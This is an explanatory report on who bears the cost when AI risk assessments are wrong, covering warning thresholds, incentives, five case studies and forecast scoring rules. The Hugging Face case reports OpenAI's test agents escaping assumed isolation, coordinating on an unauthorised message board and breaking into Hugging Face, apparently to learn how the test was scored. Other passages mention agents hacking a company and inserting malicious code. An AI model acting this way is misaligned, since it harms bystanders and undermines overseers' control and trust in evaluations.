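# Who bears the cost when AI risk assessments turn out wrong

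## What a wrong AI risk assessment is, and who can lose by it

An AI risk assessment is a judgment about what an AI system can do, or about how much harm it may cause and how likely that is. A company makes one when it decides whether a new model is safe to release. Governments, research groups and forecasters also make them. These assessments affect which systems reach the public, which laws pass and which careers people train for. People who make a wrong assessment often lose little by it.

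We can trace the losses by distinguishing three roles. The *assessor* issues the judgment. The *relying party* acts on it. This could be a hospital that buys the system, a regulator who allows it, or a student who avoids a profession because an expert expects machines to take it over. The *loss-bearer* is anyone who is worse off when the judgment is wrong, whether or not they relied on it. Suppose a developer reports that its software agent is unlikely to leak private data, a bank installs the agent because of that report, and the agent then leaks customer records. The developer is the assessor, the bank is the relying party, and much of the loss falls on customers who may never have heard of the agent.

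One party can have more than one role. A developer relies on its own assessment when it releases a model and bears part of the loss if customers leave or sue. But in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that the people most affected by these systems have "little ability to scrutinize or contest" the outcomes.

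### Who assesses, and who pays them

Developers' own safety teams have the closest view of a model, and the developers pay them. One example of such a team's work is the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models working inside important organisations, automated research that advances technology too fast to manage, help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and help with new kinds. For each, Anthropic described how the harm could come about, what its models could do and what safeguards it had, and then rated the risk. The ratings ranged from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new weapons. Anthropic also weighed the risks against the benefits itself and decided to go ahead, concluding that its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit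 test", partly because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial work.

Publishing all this lets outsiders argue with it, though GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, notes that such reports still rely largely on self-reporting. The reports come under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities that Anthropic (2023) first released. They also rely on judgment calls. In February 2026 the company wrote that ruling out one important capability had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

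Outside evaluators test models and review developers' claims. The nonprofit METR measures what AI agents can do on their own and investigates incidents. Its funding comes from donations, including money from the British government's AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in January 2026. It raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI agents, though philanthropy still pays for part of its work. Since Apollo wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, a developer whose model it tests could also be its customer.

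Even an evaluator who charges nothing needs the developer's cooperation. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers take part voluntarily and have strong influence over the terms, and evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for a test. An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may worry that the developer will refuse access to the next model.

Forecasters and academics mostly work less directly with the models. They produce trend estimates, tests that anyone can run, and probabilities or dates for future capabilities. Universities and research grants pay for much of the academic work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but government agencies and AI companies such as Google also fund it or contract with it.

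Governments also employ assessors, at taxpayers' expense. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially less. Both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. An official who uses such tests to decide whether a product may go ahead is also making an assessment, even without stating a probability.

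### When a probability judgment is wrong

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack within a year, and this happens, that alone does not prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

The attack is still evidence, because a rival who had said 50% gave it five times the probability. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now lean towards the rival. But separating bad judgment from bad luck requires a record of many forecasts. If someone makes a hundred separate forecasts at 10%, about ten of the events should happen. Luck could ordinarily produce anything from four to sixteen, but not thirty. Forecasters call the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies *calibration*.

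Track records are a poor test of assessments of rare events. If an assessor puts the chance of an event at 1% when it is really 5%, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that twenty independent cases will pass without one, and the assessor will look accurate. Assessments of AI catastrophe are even harder to test, because there are few comparable cases and one mistaken assumption can affect all of them. Ratings in words add to the difficulty, because nobody can check whether "very low" dangers happen as often as predicted without knowing whether the phrase means one in fifty or one in a million.

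A critic can still examine the reasoning before any disaster happens. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section in the first version it received of Anthropic's February report, then wrote an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

A risk assessment can also be wrong without anyone getting hurt. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers Anthropic's August disclosure that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where roughly 50,000 people gave feedback on its models. Anthropic had overlooked those platforms in its February report. Staff read the 62 suspicious transcripts that could not be explained by Anthropic's own teams or planned tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February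 risk rating retroactively, from very low to low.

*Responsible forecasting* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2024) compares cases of this kind to a drunk driver who gets home safely. Philosophers and lawyers still disagree about whether exposing people to a risk harms them even when nothing follows. The paper's example of the reverse problem is the 2009 earthquake that killed about 300 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila. A court convicted a group of seismologists of manslaughter for failing to warn residents, but most of the convictions were overturned on appeal. Philosophers use the term *moral luck* for blame that depends on things outside a person's control, and Rostami-Tabar and colleagues think the scientists arguably had bad moral luck.

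Someone can have to pay without being at fault, though. An insurer pays when a house it covers burns down, even if it estimated the chance of fire perfectly, and nobody thinks it did wrong. Likewise, making assessors pay when things go badly need not imply that they did anything wrong, provided they knew the terms beforehand and could charge for the risk.

### Misses, false alarms and when to warn

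An AI risk assessment can understate or overstate a risk. A *miss* is a danger or capability that the assessor judged unlikely or small and that then appears. A *false alarm* is one that the assessor judged likely or large and that does not appear. After a miss, people suffer harm they might have prevented. After a false alarm, they may needlessly go without a useful medicine or give up a career.

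How likely must a danger be before an assessor should warn? Call the cost of a miss M and the cost of a false alarm F, and let p be the probability of the danger. M counts only the extra loss that comes from not having had a warning. Staying silent then has an expected cost of p × M, since it hurts only if the danger is real. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Warning is cheaper on average when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

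p > F / (M + F)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, so the assessor should warn when the probability of harm is above about 9%. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

When the threshold for warning is low, most warnings will be false. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf* (2004), worked this out for the shepherd boy in the fable. Six villagers who run to the field for an hour, at $10 each, lose $60. A wolf that eats three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The villagers lose the $60 whenever they respond, whether or not there is a wolf, so a false alarm costs $60 and a miss costs $540 more than a correct alarm. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false without his having done anything wrong.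 The villagers in the story stopped coming after a false alarm rate of about 67%.

If people stop listening after false alarms, each false alarm makes later warnings less useful, so F is larger than it looked. Roulston and Smith found that when users react this way, a warning threshold above the simple one can serve them better. It is less certain how much a given audience will stop listening, and people may forgive false alarms if they understand the basis for them.

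For AI, the hard part is usually determining M and F. Two people can agree that a model has a 3% chance of enabling a disaster and still disagree about delaying it, because one thinks the disaster would be a hundred times as harmful as the delay and the other thinks ten times. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement.

### When the assessor's costs differ from everyone else's

The rule gives the right threshold for society only if M and F are society's losses. An assessor who follows their own interest will use their own losses instead. For example, if a miss harms society a hundred times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold is about 1%, but a self-interested assessor's threshold will depend on how much of each loss the assessor bears.

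| Share of a miss the assessor pays | Share of a false alarm the assessor pays | Assessor gains by warning above |
|---|---|---|
| all | all | 1% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 1% | all | 50% |
| all | 1% | 0.01% |

A developer may be close to the third row. If it delays a launch over a danger that was never there, it loses the sales itself, while most of the harm from a missed danger may fall on strangers. It would then serve its own interests best by staying quiet about any danger that is less than 50% likely. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of pressure inside companies, where safety teams can be pushed to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. The bottom row fits an official whom the public would blame for a disaster but never for a good product that wasn't released.

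In an example from weather forecasting, *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) gives two hypothetical tables of losses from rain warnings, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. Both tables assign a loss of 100 points to a severe storm with no warning. For a red warning before a nearly dry day, the loss is 25 points for the member of the public and 70 for the forecaster. Based on those entries alone, and with a choice only between a red warning and none, the member of the public would want a red warning if the chance of the storm were above 25%, but the forecaster would issue one only if it were above 41%.

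The full model had four warning levels and used rainfall records from the English county of Devon. Given the same probabilities, the member of the public should have received red warnings for the three heaviest of eight forecast categories, but the forecaster never issued one. The loss figures are invented, so they cannot show what real forecasters care about. Still, the automatic tool the UK Met Office used to suggest warnings behaved much more like the model's forecaster, with only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

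One response is for assessors to publish the probability and let others decide what to do. Roulston and Smith favour this, because a yes or no hides the forecaster's assumptions about how much errors would harm the user. A bank and a hospital could then apply different thresholds to the same probability. But assessors with something to lose can distort a probability as easily as a warning, so this works only if they also have a reason to report it honestly.

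### Moral hazard, and what an assessor can lose

An assessor who pays 5% of both costs, as in the second row of the table, picks the right threshold but has too little reason to work hard at getting the probability right. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing prevents $10 million of damage on average, so it is well worth doing. But a developer that would pay only 5% of the damage saves just $500,000 on average, which is less than the testing costs, so it skips the testing.

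Economists use the term *moral hazard* when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss, as when a driver parks carelessly because the insurer will replace the car. An *external cost* is a loss that a decision puts on people who had no part in it, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to its neighbours. AI risk assessment can involve both. A bank that buys an AI system can bargain with the developer over who pays if the system fails, but the bank's customers and other bystanders can't, because they have no contract with the developer.

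The remedies differ in what they put at risk for the assessor:

- Reputation is the cheapest thing to put at risk, but it depends on people noticing failures. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues observe that many organisations have little incentive to report their forecasting failures, and that some hide them.
- Forecasting tournaments put a score at risk. They grade probabilities with formulas that reward forecasters for reporting what they believe.
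- With a bet, a prediction market or a bond, the assessor loses a stake of money if the forecast fails. Rules that make a lender keep part of each loan it sells work on the same principle.
- Courts can order an assessor to pay damages to the people it harmed, though a firm with too few assets cannot pay them.
- An outside evaluator can lose the client. This pushes towards accuracy only if the client wants accuracy, so it matters a great deal who does the hiring.
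- An insurer that covers AI accidents puts its own capital behind its estimate of the risk. If it charges too little, it pays the difference in claims, and if it charges too much, customers can go to a competitor.

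## Cases: who made the judgment and who paid

In the five cases below, three assessors missed something and one raised a false alarm. The fifth case, a government order, may have been a false alarm or a reasonable precaution.

### Toronto's beach forecasts

In June 2022 Toronto's public health department began using a predictive model to decide when people could swim at Sunnyside and Marie Curtis Park East, two of the city's most often contaminated beaches. A Montreal startup called Cann Forecast supplied the model, according to a report from The Information in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The model's appeal was speed, because laboratory results arrive about a day after sampling, which makes warnings based on them about a day out of date. The City of Toronto's *about beach water quality* page explains that predictive modelling estimates today's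 contamination from conditions such as rainfall, wind direction and the murkiness of the water.

The tool's developer claimed that it was over 90% accurate. But the 2022 article *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that on most of the days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open because of the tool's assessments. The tool was also less accurate than the daily laboratory tests it replaced.

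A tool with a high accuracy figure can still miss most of the danger. Suppose the water at a beach is unsafe on 10 days out of 100. A tool that catches only 4 of those days, and wrongly closes the beach on 3 safe ones, is still right on 91 days out of 100. Its developer could truthfully advertise over 90% accuracy even though people swam on 6 of the 10 unsafe days.

Toronto's tool may have done worse than that. An advocate named Fleisher kept a spreadsheet comparing the forecasts with the test results, and told the Toronto Star that the forecasts were right less than half the time. The AI Incident Database also holds the Star's report. This is one person's tally, but city officials did not check the model's performance themselves over the summer because they planned to evaluate it after the season ended on Labour Day.

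Cann Forecast judged how good its tool was. The city relied on that assessment when it judged each day that the water was safe, and swimmers relied on the city's judgment. Officials dismissed residents' concerns. They later told reporters that a human always made the final decision, but did not answer when asked how often that human had overruled the tool.

Swimmers bore the risk of infection. Anyone who fell ill would have had trouble proving that the beach was the cause, so neither the city nor the company had much reason to expect a claim. The city ended the pilot and returned to laboratory testing for 2023, but in 2024 it was still improving the model and hoped to have it running by the summer of 2025.

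Developers have made similar claims to hospitals. Hundreds of U.S. hospitals used a model from Epic, a large healthcare software company, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Epic measured the model's performance, it included among the successes some patients whose doctors had already spotted the problem and started antibiotics. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model did far worse than Epic had claimed. False alarms made up 88% of its alerts and took up nurses' and doctors' time. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version a year later.

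Dutch officials faced more visible consequences for a worse failure. From 2013, the tax authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents receiving childcare benefits. They wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often demanding hundreds of thousands of euros back. The prime minister and his whole cabinet resigned over it. The tax authorities also had to pay a fine of €3.7 million, about €123 for each wrongly accused parent, and that money came from taxpayers.

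### Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind much of modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions about AI, marks this as a miss, meaning a failed prediction. In this report's terms it was a false alarm. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

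Hinton forecast what software could do and based career advice on that forecast. The Ledger tests whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, which is a fair test of the advice but not quite of the forecast. Software could read scans better than people and still leave radiologists in demand, for example if cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them, or if radiologists spent more of their day on other work. A student deciding whether to train needed to know about demand, and the advice was wrong about that.

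It is harder to tell from these figures whether anyone followed the advice. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so a student who turned away from radiology in 2016 would be missing from the workforce only from about 2021. A headcount that stops in 2023 would barely reflect the loss, and the growth since 2014 came mostly from people who had chosen radiology before Hinton spoke. Comparing applications for radiology training after 2016 with applications in other specialties would be a better test.

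Anyone who did turn away from radiology gave up a secure profession for no good reason. Hospitals and patients would have lost too, because they were already short of radiologists. Hinton suffered some embarrassment, though he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had assumed that the agents could not reach each other or the outside world. METR, the evaluator that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

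This judgment is easier to grade than a forecast of 10%. Any estimate of the risk depended on the description of the test, and that description was false because the isolation had failed for more than a thousand agents.

Hugging Face was a bystander. It had not relied on OpenAI's judgment, and it had no chance to refuse the risk or charge for bearing it. After a break-in to its systems, a company has to find out what the intruders reached, close the way in and reassure its customers, even if the intruders took nothing. Hugging Face would need a settlement or a lawsuit to recover those costs, unless a contract with OpenAI covered them.

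OpenAI, which called the break-in a "warning shot", has had bad publicity and now faces a lawsuit from the state of California over its safeguards. Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, says a series of alarming announcements by AI companies began with the attack. The attack was one of several incidents in which agents caused trouble for outsiders. In others, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, agents hacked into at least one major technology company and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

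OpenAI had only a limited legal duty to disclose the break-in. California officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI observes that the public has learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Bystanders who never learn whose agent harmed them cannot seek compensation from its developer.

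### Mathematicians and the year 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future AI capabilities. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

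The median answer, 2054, was 28 years too late, but it is hard to score because it doesn't show how much probability the researchers gave to 2026. Todd's own forecast is easier to score. He had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, so someone who had said 50% gave the actual outcome about seven times as much probability. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

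If many of the surveyed researchers shared that expectation, asking a thousand of them would not have helped much, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. Some people disagreed, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

A student who believed the median when starting a doctorate could reasonably have expected human mathematicians to lead research for most of a working life. But when Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released its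 hundreds of results, so the figure mostly excludes any reaction to that release.

This is evidence of a loss, but only weak evidence that forecasts of slow progress caused it. The young mathematicians were describing their expectations, and most had not yet left. Many would probably have chosen mathematics whatever AI researchers had told them, and may never have heard of the earlier survey. A forecast of 2030 would have helped only those willing to do something else. The solved problems also benefit everyone who uses mathematics, so the error mainly hurt people who had planned around the forecast.

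The AI researchers who answered the 2024 survey had no stake in whether their predicted dates were right. Even their reputations were fairly safe, because people remember the median and not who gave which answer.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which made them unavailable to the public. The government had been concerned since April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

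Anthropic could not sell its best products for those nineteen days, and customers who had built their work around them had to switch or wait. OpenAI's customers soon had to wait too. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Approval for a broad launch came about twelve days later. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic.

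The Commerce Department's order could have been sensible on 12 June and unnecessary by 1 July, although the quick reversal makes it look like a mistake. Officials may have needed the time to find out how dangerous the models were, or Anthropic may have made them safer in the meantime. If, to use invented figures, the interruption cost a total of $500 million and could have prevented an attack costing $50 billion, then by the rule for when to warn, the order was justified if the chance of such an attack during those nineteen days was above about 1%. People who disagree about the order will want to use different figures.

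The outcome is also weak evidence of whether the judgment was right. If nobody used the models for a major attack while they were unavailable, that is what we would expect whether or not the danger was real. The absence of a major attack after 1 July would be better evidence of a false alarm, but only if the models came back with the same abilities and safeguards they had before. The judgment was costly, but nobody outside the government can yet show that it was wrong.

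The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to how officials acted. They imposed the export controls ten days after a 2 June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, without explicit authority from Congress and with very little public explanation. At the time, the Defense Department was also fighting Anthropic in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

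That quarrel raises the possibility that the judgment was meant to punish the company. In the earlier calculations, an official who loses little from a false alarm will act on a very small probability of harm. An official who wanted to punish the company would count its lost sales as a benefit, and might act even if that probability were zero. There is no proof that this happened here, but without a published assessment, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the official was being cautious or vindictive.

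### The five cases compared

| Case | Assessor's judgment | Who relied on it | Who lost | What the assessor lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto beaches, 2022 (miss) | Cann Forecast: over 90% accurate. City: safe to swim | The city, then swimmers | Swimmers, who risked infection | The pilot ended |
| Radiologists, 2016 (false alarm) | Geoffrey Hinton: stop training them | Possibly medical students | Anyone deterred, and patients during a shortage | Some embarrassment |
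| Hugging Face, 2026 (miss) | OpenAI: the test was isolated | OpenAI itself | Hugging Face, a bystander | Bad publicity and a lawsuit from California |
| Mathematics, 2024 (miss) | AI researchers: about 2054 | Possibly students | Early-career mathematicians | Almost nothing |
| Export controls, 2026 (unclear) | Commerce Department: too dangerous for public access | Officials themselves | Anthropic and its customers | Public criticism |

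Of the assessors, the companies Cann Forecast and OpenAI had the most to lose. Cann Forecast had a customer and OpenAI had a business to protect, but neither incentive prevented the failure. In the two career forecasts, the assessors risked only their reputations, and the people most likely to suffer were students who could not easily reverse their choice.

### Where AI harm lands, and who sues

Five selected cases cannot show who usually bears AI losses. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, examined far more cases in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), a study of incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurers' policy filings. Martin Hinton (2026), an insurance journalist, describes their findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

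Romanosky and Robinson looked at 713 public incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Of these, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes, which are fake or altered media that impersonate real people. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits they looked at, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models, as when authors sued Anthropic over its use of pirated books. So most of the lawsuits were about how companies had built AI systems, even though most of the recorded incidents involved what people did with them.

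One likely reason is that copyright owners make good plaintiffs. They can show what they own, and the developer that copied it is easy to find and has money. The victim of a deepfake may never learn who made it, and the culprit may have nothing worth suing for. The victim could sue the software's developer instead, but would have to show that the developer was responsible for what a stranger did with it.

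*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), another study of reported incidents, found that most of the incidents harmed people who had not interacted directly with the AI system. According to the study, its data are probably not representative of real-world harms, partly because some kinds of harm are more likely to be reported than others.

Court records also have gaps. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares recorded AI incidents with opinions from US federal courts. Failures and limitations of AI systems themselves made up 26% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of the incidents, but less than 5% of the opinions were on similar topics. Federal opinions are an incomplete record of disputes, since many disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion and others go to state courts. Still,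 federal judges seem to have written little about failures of AI systems, the harms that a developer's safety assessment is most directly about.

These shares depend heavily on what researchers count. *Visible to the Court* puts 8.5% of incidents under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, compared with RAND's 84%. RAND counted only incidents involving generative AI, and its category included all deepfakes, even those that another classification might count as fraud.

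The lawsuit figures differ too. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re of more than 700 generative AI suits in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Copyright claims made up 11.2% of those and patent claims 11.9%, or roughly 160 suits together, which is close to RAND's 150. The two counts may therefore include similar numbers of intellectual property suits but differ in how many other suits they include.

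These figures don't measure how often risk assessments are wrong, because a developer may have correctly predicted that people would use its software for deepfakes and released it anyway. They also count one fake video of a politician the same as an attack by 700 agents. And they leave out some of the losses in the cases above. RAND's 713 incidents exclude Toronto's tool because it was not generative, and a student who gives up radiology or mathematics because of a bad forecast has no incident to report and nobody to sue.

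Businesses that use AI systems made by others also rarely appear in RAND's incidents and lawsuits, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Yet Gallagher Re concludes that these businesses carry most of the risk. Both could be right, because a company can be exposed to a loss for years before an incident or lawsuit occurs.

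## Scoring rules: how a probability forecast is graded

The AI researchers who expected a major mathematical problem to remain unsolved until about 2054 were wrong by 28 years. They lost nothing, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how to grade their answers. A scoring rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. An employer or a tournament can use that number to decide a bonus, prize or ranking.

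Weather forecasters needed such formulas early, because they make many forecasts and soon learn the results. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out what would please the grader than to work out the weather. He proposed a score meant to make that pointless. Let q be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then:

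(q − x)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about something false scores 1. (Brier's own formula counts the error twice, once for rain and once for no rain, so his scores are double these.)

The main alternative is the logarithmic score. Its penalty is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 either way. If the event happens, a 1% forecast receives a penalty of 4.6, and a 0% forecast receives an infinite penalty.

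Suppose two forecasters, Mara and Jon, estimate the chances of five problems with a new AI agent in its first year:

| Problem | Happened? | Mara said | Mara's Brier score | Jon said | Jon's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users bypass its safety rules | yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| It leaks customer data | no | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| It deletes a client's files | no | 10% | 0.01 | 5% | 0.0025 |
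| It buys something without permission | yes | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Criminals use it for fraud | yes | 30% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.9025 |
| Average | | | 0.158 | | 0.1825 |

Both were on the right side of 50% four times out of five, and Jon scored better on each of those four. But his Brier penalty for giving fraud a 5% chance was larger than Mara's total for all five questions. The logarithmic score also favours Mara, with 0.48 to Jon's 0.64. But five questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. If there had been no fraud, Jon's average Brier score would have been 0.0025, against Mara's 0.078.

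### Why the best report is the honest one

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is *strictly* proper if they expect a worse score from any other report.

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. With probability p the event happens and costs (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't happen and costs q². The expected penalty is:

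p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p) by reporting a different number. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 10%, and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

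Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and x, without the square. The expected penalty would then be p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q falls whenever p is below 50%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30%, but only 0.30 for reporting 0%. Under that rule, a self-interested assessor would report 0% for every danger they believed was less likely than not.

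A proper score also rewards forecasters for gathering information. Suppose a forecaster would give 30% to every model in a batch, but a week of testing would show which half have a 10% risk and which half have a 50% risk. Testing would lower the average expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.17. Whether that is worth a week of work depends on how much money each penalty point is worth.

The proof also shows how forecasters can cheat if they choose their own questions. Even someone who knows the exact probability has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is largest for events near 50%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.09 should skip any question where the probability is between 10% and 90% to protect that average, however well they understand the question. A developer could get an impressive average in the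 same way by putting numbers only on its easiest risks. Scores are directly comparable only when everyone answers the same questions.

### Small probabilities

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident and its developer reports 0.1%. If the accident would be 500 times as bad as a needless delay, a warning is justified when the chance of an accident is above about 0.2%. Anyone relying on the developer's figure would therefore not give a warning, even though the true risk justifies one.

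The Brier score barely registers the difference. The expected extra penalty is (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081, on top of 0.0099 that even an honest developer would expect to lose. Under the logarithmic score, the extra penalty is:

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

An honest developer would expect a penalty of 0.056 under the logarithmic score. Understating the risk tenfold therefore raises the expected penalty by less than 1% under the Brier score and by about a quarter under the logarithmic score.

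The understated report scores better under either rule until an accident happens, because 0.1% is closer to zero than 1% is. No company releases 1,000 models with comparable and independent risks, but even after that many cases, the understated report would have about a 7% chance of having the better total Brier score and about a 1% chance of having the better total logarithmic score.

Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in their review. A proper score for a yes-or-no event works like an average of the losses of many imaginary users, each of whom acts when the probability passes a different threshold. The Brier score counts every threshold from 0 to 1 equally. The developer's false report misleads only users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%, who are less than 1% of the total. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so a user who acts at 0.2% counts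 about 125 times as much as one who acts at 50%. It is therefore better for grading estimates of catastrophe, but its penalty is infinite when an event forecast at 0% happens, and nobody can pay that. An organiser could cap the loss at 9.2 points by setting a minimum report of, say, 0.01%.

People may also struggle to estimate such small probabilities. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of the chance of human extinction were about a million times lower when the questions asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A scoring rule cannot correct this kind of error for an event that happens at most once.

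### When the assessor gains from a lower number

The proof of honesty assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. A developer may also gain from a low risk estimate, because it can launch sooner or spend less on safeguards. Suppose it gains b dollars for each unit of probability by which it lowers its report, and pays s dollars per Brier point. Its expected payoff is:

b(p − q) − s[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

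Lowering the report a little further brings in b and costs 2s(p − q). These balance when:

q = p − b/(2s)

If s is small, the developer heavily understates the risk, and if b/(2s) is larger than p, it reports zero. The distortion shrinks as s grows but never reaches zero. If a developer gains $1 million for each percentage point it takes off the reported risk, b is $100 million, since b is the gain for a full unit of probability, or 100 percentage points. Keeping the distortion to one percentage point then requires s = $100 million / (2 × 0.01) = $5 billion.

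With that much at stake, even an assessor who honestly reported 5% would owe about $4.5 billion if the event happened and $12.5 million if it did not. A fixed fee could compensate for the average loss, but few evaluators could survive the larger one. Understating the risk by one percentage point also matters a lot when the danger is rare, because it turns a true risk of 1% into a report of zero. Keeping that report at 0.9% would take a stake of $50 billion per Brier point.

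The logarithmic score is cheaper for this purpose. The same calculation gives p − q = (b/s) × q(1 − q), so the distortion shrinks as the probability gets smaller. Keeping the forecast for a 1% risk at 0.9% would take about $890 million per point, and the assessor would owe about $4.2 billion if the event happened. That is less than a tenth of the $49 billion owed under the Brier score, but still more than most assessors have.

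The pressure can also push estimates up. A company that sells protection against AI attacks may gain from higher estimates, and an official who expects blame for a miss may prefer them too. By the same formula, the report then rises by b/(2s). When an assessor has a large interest in the answer, reducing b, for instance by changing who pays for the assessment, would usually be more practical than raising s into the billions.

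### Contests with a single winner

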